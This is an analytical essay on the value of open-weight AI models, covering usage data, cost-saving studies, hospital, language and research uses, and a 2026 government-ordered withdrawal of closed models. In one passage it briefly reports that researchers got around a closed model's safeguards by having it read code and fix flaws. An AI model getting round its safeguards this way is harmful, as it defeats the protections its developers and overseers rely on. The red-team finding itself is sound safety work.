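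Closed models still receive nearly three-quarters of customer spending through OpenRouter. Given each group's share of tokens, a closed model's token costs on average about eight to ten times as much as an open model's. Customers may be sending bulk work to cheap open models and harder or more valuable work to closed ones, though the totals alone cannot confirm this.

OpenRouter acknowledges that it "isn't the whole market". It serves developers and companies that want access to many models through one connection. Its figures exclude people who use a chatbot's own app, companies that buy directly from a developer such as OpenAI, and anyone who runs a model on their own machines. The first two groups mostly use closed models, so leaving them out makes open models look more popular than they are. Leaving out the third has the opposite effect. The first error is probably larger, since the best-known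 chatbots run on closed models. Huang's estimate of one token in four, from early 2026, was meant to cover AI as a whole, but it predates most of the growth on OpenRouter.

Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that open-weight models also processed most of the tokens (56%) in August on a second service of the same type, run by the web-hosting company Vercel. OpenRouter's result is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one company. However, both services attract customers who compare models and can switch easily when a cheaper one appears, and neither count includes customers such as a bank with a three-year contract for a closed model.

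Surveys reach some of the users these figures miss. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. These percentages cover only developers who already use AI models, and they do not measure how heavily anyone relies on them. Open models reached production, meaning use in a finished product or service, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

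### The models a restriction would reach

Download totals are evidence against a restriction only to the extent that it would affect the models being downloaded. Proposals that aim to prevent catastrophe would affect models that make up a tiny share of Hugging Face's downloads. President Biden's 2023 order addressed models with at least tens of billions of parameters. Even a limit of 10 billion would be about 440 times the size of all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Models with more than 100 billion parameters account for 1% of all-time downloads, and a ban on publishing models of that size would apply only to new ones, so the existing models would remain available.

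The critics are right that download totals provide almost no argument for publishing the next frontier model, because the totals come from much smaller models. Billions of requests for a search tool from 2021 do show that people depend on open weights, and they would be a very good argument against deleting that tool.

The inference has limits because size is only a rough guide to ability. The small Llama 3 model, for example, beat Llama 2. A restriction based on capability could eventually cover models small enough to be popular downloads, and today's gap between the most used and the most capable models might then narrow.

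The totals are also much more relevant to rules that single out models by country. The clause in the Senate's draft defence bill would cover listed Chinese models of any size and anything derived from them. If the list included Qwen, the Defense Department would have to stop using small Qwen models and their derivatives as well as the large ones. A similar rule for the whole economy would affect some of the most popular open models in the world, most of which are far too weak to be relevant to arguments about catastrophe.

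### Hosted use of large models

Defenders of open release can reply that downloads are a poor measure of how much large models are used. Hardly anyone can run a model with a trillion weights at home, so its users reach it through a hosting company, and Hugging Face's download counts don't include them.

A large model can have many users but few downloads, because a hosting company can serve many people from each copy it downloads. OpenRouter sent requests to 131 hosting companies in 2026. If each had offered the same large model and wastefully downloaded it separately for a thousand servers, the total would have been 131,000 downloads, about as many as all-MiniLM-L6-v2 receives in 26 minutes. Moonshot's low download count therefore doesn't prove that few people use its models. The company publishes almost nothing below 70 billion weights, and its models were downloaded some 36 million times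 in the first seven months of 2026, about one fifty-fifth of Qwen's total.

OpenRouter's figures show that many people use recent open models through hosts. Mozilla found that eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens there in August had open weights, and seven of those eight came from Chinese developers. Moonshot, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Z.ai all concentrate on large models, so large models probably took a substantial share of the tokens, though OpenRouter's totals do not show how many went to models above any particular size.

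OpenRouter's customers would also notice a freeze on new releases much sooner than users of all-MiniLM-L6-v2. If developers had stopped publishing weights in December 2025, these customers would still have had the open models that then supplied 31% of OpenRouter's tokens, but not the later ones that, according to OpenRouter, made open models capable enough for agents and raised the share to 78%. Usage data can therefore help defend the release of large models, if defenders cite hosted tokens rather than download totals.

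The loss to hosted users is harder to estimate because they never handle the weights. If a developer could no longer publish a model, it could still sell access from its own servers, and most hosted users could send it the same requests. They would lose the choice between hosts, which often compete to serve the same model, and would probably pay more. American customers of a Chinese model would also have to send their data to the Chinese developer instead of an American host. Not everyone who left open models would buy as many tokens elsewhere. Between early January and late November, the average price of a token on OpenRouter fell by 84% while the number of paid tokens grew 52-fold, which suggests that much of the use exists only because it is cheap.

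The effect of a restriction also depends on which government imposes it. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), models from seven Chinese companies accounted for 83% of OpenRouter's open-weight tokens. An American rule that covered only American developers would not restrict that use.

### Small models made from large ones

Defenders can also reply that developers distil small models from large open ones, as DeepSeek did with R1. If that is common, the download totals are relevant to a limit on large models after all.

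Distillation works better with access to the weights, because a developer can train a small model on the probability that the large one assigns to every possible next token, while a paid interface often returns only the text. Large open models also serve as starting points for other large models. The AI Wire notes that most American releases above 100 billion weights in 2026 were built on Chinese models, though many of those releases were compressed or converted versions rather than substantially new models.

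However, the reply mostly fails for the most popular downloads. The thirteen leading models that date from 2022 are older than Meta's first LLaMA, so none of them can descend from it or from the large open models that came later. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 does depend on distillation, but its original teacher had only about 110 million weights, and no proposal aimed at preventing catastrophe would restrict a model that small.

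The reply has more force for small models that developers have yet to make, but even these can be distilled from a large model that is never published. Google keeps its Gemini models closed and publishes the smaller Gemma family, and it is still the second-largest source of derivatives on Hugging Face. Alibaba could likewise keep a large Qwen model private and publish small ones distilled from it. An independent laboratory or a university would need its own large model or permission from a company that had one. A cap on publishing large models would therefore most restrict distillation by outsiders. Neither Hugging Face's download totals nor OpenRouter's token totals include a separate figure for the small models that outsiders distill.

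## What the use of open models is worth

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates that open models saved their users between $350 million and $1.23 billion in 2025. It also estimates that users of closed models could have saved $24.8 billion that year by switching to open models that were both better and cheaper. Those users did not switch, so a ban on open models would not have taken these savings from them.

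### The price gap

Nagle and Yue recorded daily prices and token counts on OpenRouter from May to September 2025, when the service handled roughly 1% of spending on model APIs. If several companies hosted the same open model, Nagle and Yue used the lowest price. They took test scores from Artificial Analysis and from LM Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. Open models accounted for about a fifth of the tokens but 4% of the revenue. Weighted by use, a million input tokens cost an average of $1.86 on closed models and $0.23 on open ones, which is 87% less.

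These averages cover very different models. OpenAI's o1-pro cost $150 per million tokens, while many open models cost less than 10 cents, so part of the price gap might reflect higher quality. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, open models averaged about 90% of the closed models' score.

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) instead used a regression on 152 models to compare the prices of open and closed models with the same test scores, reasoning features and maximum input length. Open models were still 87 to 90% cheaper, so the quality that benchmarks measure explains very little of the price gap. They suggest that benchmarks may miss real advantages of closed models, or that customers may value open models less because of weaker brands, privacy worries or poorer support.

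Both studies took their prices from OpenRouter, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Demirer and colleagues also had records of business customers on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, but the only widely used models there were OpenAI's. One of the four authors works for Amazon and two work for Microsoft. Both companies sell access to open and closed models. Nagle advises the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, as its chief economist.

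### From the price gap to $24.8 billion

Nagle and Yue estimated the possible saving by simulating a switch from closed models to open ones. For each week from June to August 2025, they took every closed model in use and looked for an open model that scored higher on a benchmark and cost less. If they found one, they moved all of the closed model's tokens to it. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for example, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by 75% to 67% on GPQA and by 52% to 46% on a programming test, and it cost $0.18 per million tokens against $2.00. They repeated this with four benchmarks, choosing among the open candidates by highest score, lowest price, or best ratio of the two.

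On average, 79% of the tokens processed by closed models could have gone to an open model that was both better and cheaper. Switching would have cut the average price by 71% and raised benchmark scores by 14%.

Nagle and Yue then estimated the size of the whole market. Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter, had reported that spending on model APIs rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in about six months. Nagle and Yue took the first figure as spending for all of 2024 and the second as spending for the first half of 2025. They fitted an exponential curve to the two amounts, which gave $26.7 billion for the second half of 2025 and $35.1 billion for the full year. They multiplied the full-year figure by their median saving of 70.6% to get $24.8 billion.

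The result depends heavily on the growth curve. Straight-line growth fits the same two amounts but gives a market of $21.2 billion and a saving of only $15 billion. Nagle and Yue also estimated the market from Google's token counts and from OpenAI's revenue, which gave larger totals and savings of up to $48.3 billion. They call all these market sizes order-of-magnitude estimates.

Menlo's own later figure is far lower than any of them. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), published in December, combined a survey of about 500 American business decision-makers with a market model and put API spending for the whole year at $12.5 billion. If companies had spent $8.4 billion by June, they would have spent only $4.1 billion in the second half of the year, even though the market was growing very fast. More probably, the $8.4 billion was an annual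 rate, or what companies would spend in twelve months at the mid-2025 pace, and Nagle and Yue counted it as six months' spending. With a market of $12.5 billion, the possible saving is $8.8 billion.

Even that may not be the right market. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* lists four widely cited 2025 figures for business revenue from AI. The largest is 40 times the smallest, partly because some cover only the United States and others cover the world.

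Whatever the size of the market, users could not have kept the full saving, because the estimate leaves out the cost of switching. Nagle told Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, that moving a system built around a closed model can be costly in the short run. Customers may also value a supplier they can hold legally responsible, or reliability that benchmarks do not measure. Nagle and Yue found that open models got 63 to 88% less use than closed models with similar prices and scores. Some users have good reasons to avoid open models, but others are mistaken, for example in believing that using one makes a company's data public.

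### One firm and three alternatives

A firm's marginal benefit from an open model is what it saves compared with its best alternative. Suppose a firm runs 100 billion tokens a year through Qwen 235B to answer customers' emails. At $0.18 per million tokens, it pays $18,000. It could use GPT-4.1 at $2.00, or an imaginary closed model that does the job equally well for $0.30. It could also use an older open model at $0.10, but its staff would spend $15,000 worth of time correcting extra mistakes.

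| Alternative | Yearly bill | Cost of extra mistakes | Saving from Qwen 235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | $200,000 | none | $182,000 |
| Cheap closed model | $30,000 | none | $12,000 |
| Older open model | $10,000 | $15,000 | $7,000 |

If a government removed every open model, the firm would move to the cheap closed model and lose $12,000 a year, not $182,000. If the government had instead blocked new releases before Qwen 235B came out, the firm would have kept the older open model and lost $7,000 a year.

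Neither rule would raise costs for a second firm that still pays for GPT-4.1. The firm could save $182,000 by switching to an open model, and Nagle and Yue added up savings of this kind to reach $24.8 billion. But it could save $170,000 of that by moving to the cheap closed model instead. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that newer, cheaper closed models could provide some of the savings they attribute to open ones.

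Switching costs help explain why firms keep the models they already use. If rewriting and testing its prompts costs a firm $50,000, it recoups that in under four months by moving from GPT-4.1 to Qwen. If it moves from the cheap closed model instead, recouping the cost takes more than four years, and both models will be obsolete by then.

The value of a newer model also depends on the task. Demirer and colleagues found that OpenRouter's customers used much weaker models for translation than for programming. A translation business could probably keep an older open model for years with little loss, while a software company might fall behind within months.

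### What users would have lost in 2025

Nagle and Yue also calculated the reverse case, in which open models disappeared and each user moved to the cheapest closed model that performed at least as well. Total spending on OpenRouter would have risen by 1.0 to 3.5%. Applied to a market of $35.1 billion, that is an increase of $350 million to $1.23 billion. With Menlo's later figure of $12.5 billion, the increase would be about $125 million to $440 million.

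The extra cost was small partly because open models had a small share of the market and partly because the replacements were fairly cheap. Open models earned about 4.2% of OpenRouter's revenue, so an increase of 1.0 to 3.5% of total revenue would have raised their users' bills by roughly 24 to 84%. The average closed token cost eight times as much as the average open one, but these users could have avoided that price by choosing closed budget models such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite.

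This reverse estimate is much closer to the loss from a restriction than the $24.8 billion is, although it describes the sudden loss of every open model, which few people propose. It also assumes that everyone would keep buying the same number of tokens. Demirer and colleagues found that when one host of an open model charged 1% less, it received about 1.1% more tokens. They expect demand across the whole market to respond less to price in the short run, so most users would probably pay the higher price at first. Users who stopped buying tokens instead would lose less than the extra bill, because otherwise they would have paid it.

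The reverse estimate leaves out anything users can do only with the weights, such as fine-tuning a model or keeping data on their own machines. Nagle and Yue think the value of open models as a basis for fine-tuning and further research may exceed the savings they measured.

### The study Meta commissioned

Companies' own accounts of their savings could help check these calculations. In May 2025 the Linux Foundation published a study Meta had commissioned on the economic effects of open-source AI. Meta's *New Study Shows Open Source AI Is Catalyst for Economic Growth* (2025) reports that two-thirds of the organisations surveyed believed open-source AI was cheaper to deploy than closed AI, and that 89% of organisations using AI used open-source AI in some form.

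Nagle (2025), in *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy*, explains that the Linux Foundation's researchers reviewed existing work from industry and universities, so the percentages come from earlier surveys rather than a single sample of their own. The percentages are also hard to convert into monetary value. A manager's belief that open models are cheaper is not a measured saving, and the 89% includes any company that uses open-source AI anywhere in its systems.

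Nagle also cites his earlier finding that companies would spend 3.5 times as much on software if open-source software did not exist. That finding does not carry over to AI models. When Nagle and Yue later studied models directly, they found that spending would rise by at most 3.5% if there were no open ones.

Meta had an obvious interest in the study because it published the Llama models. ITPro's *Meta faces new ‘open washing’ accusations with AI whitepaper* reports complaints that Meta was using the study to promote Llama as open source despite the limits in its licence. The study is reasonable evidence that many companies use open-source AI and expect to save money with it, but very weak evidence of how much they save. In June 2025 Nagle listed a detailed cost comparison of open and closed AI among the research still to be done.

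### The effect on closed models' prices

Open models may also save money for people who never use them. If a closed developer's customers can switch to an open model that is nearly as good, the developer has a reason to charge less. Nagle (2025), in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, calls open models "the competitive floor" for this reason.

Competition keeps down the price of open models themselves. Nagle and Yue counted 16 companies selling access to DeepSeek-V3, and any other company with enough chips could have joined them. Five sellers offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but all charged the same price, presumably because Anthropic set it.

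There is much less evidence that open models lower the price of closed ones. Nagle and Yue write only that they "likely" do. Demirer and colleagues found that most closed models kept their launch price for as long as they were on sale. Closed models' prices changed in 0.9% of weekly observations, weighted by use, compared with 10.5% for open models. Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If open releases had pushed closed developers into competing on the price of existing models, there should have been many more cuts.

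A closed developer can compete by offering a better model at the same price or adding a cheaper model, without cutting any existing price. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. Open models probably contributed, but so did more efficient computing and competition among closed developers. Closed developers also seem able to undercut open models as well as each other. In August 2025 xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a closed model, at subsidised prices, and within a week it had won a huge share of OpenRouter's traffic. Open models' share fell from 45% that month to 25% in December.

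Even a small reduction in closed-model prices due to open models could be worth more than the direct savings. Suppose open models kept closed prices 10% lower than they would otherwise have been in 2025. If closed models took $12 billion of the $12.5 billion that companies spent on APIs, their customers would have paid about $1.3 billion more without open models. That is about three times the top of the range for direct savings in the same market, which is $125 million to $440 million. The 10% is an assumption, and neither study measured the real figure.

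Most of that $1.3 billion would also be a transfer to customers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so society as a whole would gain much less than the customers would. Society gains mainly when lower prices make new uses affordable, such as a charity translating leaflets it would otherwise have left in English. Anyone weighing the benefits of open models against a risk to everybody should count those new uses and leave out the transfer.

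### Newer figures

Nagle and Yue's 2025 estimates are now badly out of date. By late November 2026, open models accounted for a little over a quarter of spending on OpenRouter, up from about 4% in the 2025 data. If closed replacements still cost 24 to 84% more than open models, losing the open models would raise total spending on OpenRouter by roughly 6 to 22%, about six times the increase implied by the 2025 data. This estimate is very rough because agents now produce most of the tokens, and the price gap between open models and their closed replacements in that work may be larger or smaller than the gap in 2025.

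Other 2026 research on open models covers adoption and developers' motives rather than users' savings. The Linux Foundation (2026), again with Meta, reported that 76% of Indian start-ups use open-source AI. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used data from Hugging Face to model why developers publish their models. They estimated that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate cost to the developer, so developers must be counting on later returns. Users' savings could therefore shrink even without government restrictions, if developers stopped expecting those returns and no longer published their models.

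## Uses that depend on having the weights

Estimates of savings leave out users whom no closed model can serve. A hospital may forbid staff to send patient records outside the building, and a team that wants a model to speak Javanese well may need to retrain it more extensively than a paid API allows. These users could lose far more from a restriction than token prices suggest, but only if no alternative to published weights meets their needs.

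*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, proposes alternatives to publishing the weights of models that could do extreme harm. One is a research API, which lets vetted outsiders fine-tune and probe a model that stays on the developer's servers. Another is a gated download, in which the developer sends the weights to vetted recipients to run on their own hardware. Meta released its first LLaMA models this way in 2023, and the weights leaked within days.

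### Confidential work in hospitals

University Medicine Magdeburg, a German teaching hospital, opened a chat platform to its staff in March 2025. The platform runs Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, a model with 90 billion weights, on one Nvidia H100 chip inside the hospital. The model would need 180 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight, and the chip has 80, so the hospital presumably runs a compressed version. Administrators mostly use the platform for letters, and researchers for editing papers.

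Two months after the launch, Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model*, surveyed the 322 registered users. Of the 91 who completed the questionnaire, 57 used the platform at least once a week and 40 reported saving at least half an hour of work a week. Those 40 were 44% of respondents but only 12% of registered users, and people who liked the platform were probably more likely to reply. Thirty-four respondents criticised the quality of its answers, often because it made up references or other information. The researchers did not time the work or compare the platform with a closed model. The survey is decent evidence that staff find a local model useful, but weak evidence of how much time it saves them.

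A smaller study came closer to measuring an effect on patients. At the University Medical Center in Mainz, a board of specialists recommends a treatment for each patient with head and neck cancer. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026) gave 17 of these cases to two open models, Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights and OpenAI's gpt-oss with 20 billion. Both ran on an ordinary notebook computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. The board made its own decision before reading the models' advice.

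The board changed one recommendation, after Gemma's output included a scan finding that nobody had followed up. Board members judged Gemma's advice potentially hazardous in 27% of their ratings, and gpt-oss's in 17%. Because the study included only 17 patients, the true rate of useful corrections could be anywhere from almost zero to 29%. The researchers did not measure whether the patient whose recommendation changed fared better.

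Small models fail at much of what hospitals want from them. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (Xu, Pythoud and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models with 8 to 24 billion weights at the University Hospital of Lausanne, where rules prevent staff from sending patient data to outside services. In the easiest test, the researchers hid two sentences about a purple dinosaur called Jackson in French discharge letters and asked what colour the dinosaur was. The 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 scored 0.998 out of 1. The best of the six scored only 0.34 at finding names, addresses and other identifying details in patients' records, while RoBERTa, a much smaller and older open model that the hospital had fine-tuned for the job, scored 0.94. Clinicians who rated the models' treatment advice and patient-friendly summaries were mostly dissatisfied or neutral.

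The hospital's best tool for removing patients' identities is therefore a model that no proposal aimed at preventing catastrophe would affect. The harder tasks may need larger models, which a restriction is more likely to cover.

Chinese hospitals have adopted open models on a far larger scale, with less testing. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found DeepSeek models in 48 of the country's top 100 hospitals by June 2025, less than five months after the first installation. Those hospitals had installed 58 models, at least 37 of them on private systems. The most common intended use was to help with diagnosis. Only 21 of the 58 disclosures mentioned a test before use, and none described the method. Jiang and colleagues also reviewed 27 published studies of DeepSeek in medicine, but none had tested a model that a hospital had deployed,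 so the benefit to patients remains unknown despite strong demand.

Cost limits which model a hospital can run. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare*, put the yearly cost of a 32-billion-weight version at 100,000 to 300,000 yuan, and of the full 671-billion-weight model at 2 million yuan or more. Of ten hospitals they examined outside the top 20, two ran the full model and eight ran versions with 32 or 70 billion weights.

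Hospitals may also give up some accuracy by keeping their data in-house. In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, a study of radiology reports, the open-weight models did worse than OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Chat. Commercial models also did better in *Promising performance of locally deployed large language models*, a test on questions from orthopaedic patients after surgery. A systematic review, *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making*, cites several studies in which small open models approached or beat larger closed ones after researchers had carefully adapted them to the task. But a hospital that cannot send its data out would otherwise have to use an older local model or none.

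### Models for neglected languages

AI Singapore, a national research programme, began developing its SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages in 2023. A S$70 million government programme funds SEA-LION and a second family of models. Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister, acknowledged that SEA-LION is "not a frontier model competing on the global leaderboards" (Tan (2025), in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*).

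AI Singapore built the third version of SEA-LION by further training Google's Gemma 2, whose largest version has 27 billion weights. The Indonesian company GoTo then built its model, Sahabat-AI, on top of SEA-LION and used it in Dira, a voice assistant that takes commands in local languages. GoTo's chief data officer, Ofir Shalev, said that training a model from scratch is "often prohibitively expensive" (Malay Mail, 2025).

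People had downloaded SEA-LION about 235,000 times by May 2025, according to Malay Mail. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, lists the Monetary Authority of Singapore among its users. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2* reports that 38 million monthly users of GoTo's payment app have access to the assistant Dira, though many of them may never have spoken to it. AI Singapore argues in *SEA-LION Inspires Community to Build AI Solutions That Solve Real-World Challenges* that global benchmarks often rely on Western assumptions, so it has built regional ones. Higher scores on these benchmarks would not show whether Dira helps GoTo's customers more than an assistant built on a closed model would.

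The evidence from India is thinner because it consists of a launch announcement. On 22 November 2026 the start-up Sarvam AI released an upgraded model with 105 billion weights, of which it uses about 10 billion for each token. A compressed version takes up 65 gigabytes and runs on a single graphics card with 96 gigabytes of memory, according to a Taiwanese news report, *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行* (葉, 2026). In Sarvam's comparison with its own February version, the average score on eight tests of conversational agents rose from 42.6 to 73.9, and the score on Indian languages rose from 30.1 to 79.1. Sarvam acknowledges in its documentation that these are internal results and that no third party has audited the model in banks, call centres or government offices.

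Sarvam claims performance comparable to Google's closed Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at a lower price (Kanchwala, in *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*). A closed model may therefore be a reasonable alternative for an Indian company that only needs a hosted service, but it isn't one for a government office that must keep its records on its own machines.

A restriction would affect AI Singapore and Sarvam differently. AI Singapore depends on other developers to publish a good base model. Dhruvaraj (2026) explains in *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* that Sarvam trains its models from scratch in India. Sarvam could therefore continue if everyone else stopped publishing. But an Indian ban on publishing models with more than 100 billion weights would stop Sarvam from releasing this model, even though the company compares it with one of Google's budget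 models.

### Research that others can repeat

A scientist who uses a closed model depends on the developer to keep that exact version running. If the developer changes or retires it, nobody can rerun the experiment on the same model, and a different result could come from the new model or from a mistake in the original work. With an open-weight model, the scientist can specify which weights file they used, and anyone can download it and rerun the experiment.

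Xu and colleagues left Google's medical model MedLM out of their Lausanne study because other researchers could not have reproduced the evaluation without public weights. They also made the six open models choose the most probable token at every step, which removes the deliberate randomness from their answers. A hospital also benefits from a fixed model, because its doctors keep using the same version it tested.

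Fixed weights alone don't make a result reproducible. In the Mainz study, Buhr and colleagues kept their software's default settings, so gpt-oss ran with considerable randomness and a new random seed each time. Someone who ran the same 17 cases through the same weights might get different advice, and perhaps a different number of hazardous suggestions.

An open model also cannot substitute for a closed one in research on the closed model itself. For example, a researcher studying how Claude answers medical questions has to test Claude.

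### Safety research that reads or alters the weights

Safety researchers need different kinds of access to models for different work. Seger and colleagues conclude that evaluation, or measuring what a model can do or will agree to do, often requires only the ability to send it prompts. In June 2026, for instance, researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's closed model Fable 5. According to Anthropic, they essentially asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

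Alignment research, which tries to make models act on people's intentions and values, usually requires fine-tuning. Some developers offer fine-tuning through an API, but they may restrict the training data or hide details that the researcher needs. Seger and colleagues describe a team that wanted to measure the effect of one training method by comparing two families of OpenAI models. The team had to drop the comparison because it could not find out whether the two families had started from the same base model.

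Interpretability research requires the most access because it aims to work out how a model produces its answers. A researcher might record the numbers that pass between the model's layers when it gives a true answer and when it gives a false one, and look for a consistent difference. The researcher then changes those numbers during a new answer to see whether the model switches from false to true. An interface that returns only text makes both steps impossible.

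The case for open weights here is that these methods require them. Nobody in these examples measured how much safer any model became. In 2023 Seger and colleagues thought that publishing the most capable models would add little to interpretability research, because its methods did not yet work on models that large and many outside researchers lacked the computers to run them. The claim about methods is now too old to rely on. Most universities still lack the computers, which matters because some behaviours appear only in the largest models.

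### Which uses survive the substitutes

Neither substitute serves all four uses:

| Use | Research API | Gated download |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential hospital work | Fails if data may not leave the building | Works, but thousands of hospitals would need vetting |
| Adapting a model to a language | Works for light fine-tuning | Works until someone wants to publish the result |
| Repeatable research | Works while the developer keeps the version running | Works if later researchers can also get the file |
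| Interpretability | Works if the interface exposes the model's internals | Works for researchers whom the developer accepts |

A research API would not help the hospital in Lausanne, but other hospitals have more options. Buhr and colleagues describe privacy law as a substantial compliance challenge for outside services, which is less than a ban, so some hospitals could sign a strict contract with a closed provider. A gated download would let any hospital run the model offline, but with thousands of recipients, somebody would almost certainly leak the weights.

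Few hospitals would need a gated download. The models in Magdeburg, Mainz and Lausanne have between 8 and 90 billion weights and are far from the frontier, whereas Seger and colleagues intended their alternatives to open release for models capable of extreme harm. If frontier releases were limited, these hospitals would keep their current models but miss some later improvements. The Chinese hospitals that run the full DeepSeek R1 are a partial exception, because it rivalled the leading closed models when they installed it.

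The strongest case for public weights is adapting models to languages they handle badly. Google published Gemma 2, AI Singapore retrained it and published the result as SEA-LION, and GoTo retrained SEA-LION. If Google had offered Gemma 2 only by gated download, AI Singapore could still have made SEA-LION but would have needed Google's permission to pass it on to GoTo. If Google had let every recipient pass the weights on, the gate would soon have stopped restricting access. Seger and colleagues also suggest plugins, which connect a closed model to other software after a review. A plugin would let Dira make a payment, but it would not improve the underlying model in a language it handles badly. The case is limited, though, because these teams need a good base model of moderate size and have managed without the most capable one.

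Without open weights, research would be only partly repeatable. A developer could promise to keep old versions available for ten years, or an independent archive could hold the weights and rerun experiments on request. Scientists would have to trust that the promise would be kept through changes of management, bankruptcy and government orders.

For interpretability research, a gated download is technically as good as publication, but someone has to decide who gets it. Seger and colleagues warn that developers may favour outsiders who support their commercial interests, and that researchers may end up studying only what their permissions allow. They propose that an independent body, with members from several interested groups, decide on access. Such a body would meet much of the need for access to frontier models, though a student with an unusual idea and no reputation would still do better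 with public weights. People who use a model through an API are still subject to the provider's refusals, which is why Hugging Face turned to open models after the July 2026 break-in.

Staged release would eventually serve all four uses if the tests went well, because it ends in publication.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department had used export controls to restrict them on national security grounds (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order had arrived at 5:21 that afternoon and barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

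The government had learned of the method that Amazon's researchers found. Anthropic objected that the flaws the method uncovered were minor and that other public models could find them too. On 30 June the company announced that Fable 5 was widely available again. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 returned only for government-approved American organisations.

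Nobody could have switched off the hospital platform in Magdeburg in this way. The episode is good evidence that a closed model can become unavailable without notice, but not that customers suffered great harm. Anthropic's other models kept working, and it had released the two affected ones only days earlier. Most customers could return to what they had used the week before, so they lost only the new models' improvements for two and a half weeks. The loss would have been much greater if the order had covered a model that companies had spent a year building into their products.

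A contract with a second closed supplier would have given only limited protection, because OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers in the same month, at the administration's request. Having two American suppliers protects a customer if one goes bankrupt, but much less against a decision by the government that regulates both. An open model on the customer's own machine is a better backup because the same order cannot disable it. Customers who use open models through an American host do not have this protection, since the government could order the host to stop.

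The order reinforced an older fear abroad. In *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, called the withdrawal the arrival of the "kill switch", the power to disable a service remotely. It pointed out that hosting an American service in a French data centre would not remove the danger. It also cited Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, who lost access to American digital services under US sanctions. The Council advised building European models and computing capacity, because it considered dependence on Chinese models a weakness too.

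Some companies did turn to open models that month, though perhaps for other reasons. Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* reports that Chinese models processed 25 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the last week of June, more than double the figure at the end of May. But Chinese models had already overtaken American ones several times since February. Z.ai released its strong GLM-5.2 in mid-June, and the leading Chinese models cost about a twentieth as much per token as Anthropic's latest. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, one of Nikkei Asia's examples, switched to them because its bills were rising. The OpenRouter totals group models by country of origin, so they do not show how much of the growth came from American firms.

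Records of business spending suggest a much smaller shift. The payments company Ramp found that in July, 6.1% of its customers with AI spending paid for platforms that serve open models, up from 4.5% in January (Fortune, 2026).

Critics of open release can draw the opposite lesson from June. Anthropic took a model away from all its users within hours of an order. If the flaw had been grave, that speed might have prevented a disaster, and no such order would have worked on published weights. Because published weights can't be recalled, a hospital can keep using them when a government orders a withdrawal by mistake, but an attacker can also keep using them when the order is justified. For a 12-billion-weight model on a laptop in Mainz, this permanence has almost no downside. For a model that could help someone kill thousands of people, being able to withdraw it matters more than sparing customers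 a few weeks of disruption.

Closed models would be more dependable if the rules required officials to state their grounds for recalling one, or gave hospitals time to switch. Officials could still recall a model under such rules. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process based on technical facts.

### Whether open weights spread power

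Defenders also argue that open weights keep a few companies and governments from controlling a technology that everyone will need. While Fable 5 was offline, Z.ai wrote that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people", and its shares rose more than 30% in a day (Fortune (2026)). The argument is serious, although Z.ai was also using it to advertise.

Seger and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "democratizing AI": letting more people build it, letting more people use it, sharing its profits, and giving the public a say in how companies and governments run it. They conclude that open release does most for building and least for the public's say. A company usually decides alone whether to release a model. GoTo could adapt SEA-LION, which was built on Google's Gemma 2, for Indonesian customers, but neither GoTo nor those customers had a vote on how Google trained Gemma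 2 or whether it published the weights.

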